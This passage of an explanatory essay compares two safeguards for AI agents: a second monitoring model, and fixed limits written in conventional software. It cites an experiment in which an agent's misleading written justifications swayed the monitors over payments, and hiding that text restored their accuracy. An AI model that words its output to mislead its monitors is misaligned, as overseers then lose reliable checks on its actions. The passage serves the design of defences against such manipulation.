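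The BFS's checks are harder to reproduce for text. Engineers could state a reasonable range for a speed or an altitude, but a persuasive paragraph has no such range. Developers can sometimes withhold the text from the monitors instead. Misleading text had made Zanolini's monitors refuse correct payments more often, but when he hid the agent's written justification for a payment, the refusal rate fell almost to its normal level. The monitors still had the facts they needed in their own sources. Withholding text costs less than adding a second model, and it protects every monitor that would otherwise read it.

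### Fixed limits instead of a second model

A second model may differ less from the first than ordinary software does. A developer can use a few lines of conventional code to stop an agent from paying more than a set amount, writing to certain files or contacting unapproved addresses. This code does not evaluate the agent's reasons, so no wording can change the result.

Zanolini tested a safeguard of this type. Among the twelve small models, the only ones that approved a correct payment under one attack were those reading a single source, so no way of combining the models' verdicts could both stop every fraud and allow every correct payment. Adding a rule engine, a conventional program that compares a payment's details with the records, made it possible again to do both under all the attacks in the experiment.

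Bloomfield and Rushby argue for this approach more generally in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They consider it infeasible to understand AI components nearly completely, as engineers should understand critical parts, so they want to minimise trust in these components by guarding them with simpler systems, some of them conventional software. Their *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) acknowledges that some guards will need AI themselves. Conventional software can check whether a payment matches an invoice, but it is hard to check a self-driving car's object recognition without another system that can recognise objects. Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI-based checkers should be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor.

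| | Second model of different lineage | Fixed limit in ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| What it can judge | The meaning of text and the likely purpose of a request | Only what engineers can state as an exact rule |
| Effect of misleading wording | May change its verdict | None, if the rule does not depend on free text |
| What it may share with the first model | Training data, written policy, evidence and serving code | Written policy, evidence and serving code |
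| How developers can check it | By testing it on examples | By testing it and analysing the rule |
| Typical weakness | Unpredictable misses and false alarms | Allows any harm within the limit and blocks any useful action beyond it |

A fixed limit and a second model protect against different things. A payment limit can cap the loss from a fraud that every model accepts, but it can't detect a chemistry answer that would help someone make a weapon. For an agent that acts through a few well-defined tools, a fixed limit is probably the better safeguard to add first. Engineers can write far fewer exact rules for a chatbot that only outputs text, so a second model is more useful there.

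Fixed limits can also contain design faults, because the people who write them may overlook a situation. A simple rule in conventional software shut down both of Ariane 5's SRIs.
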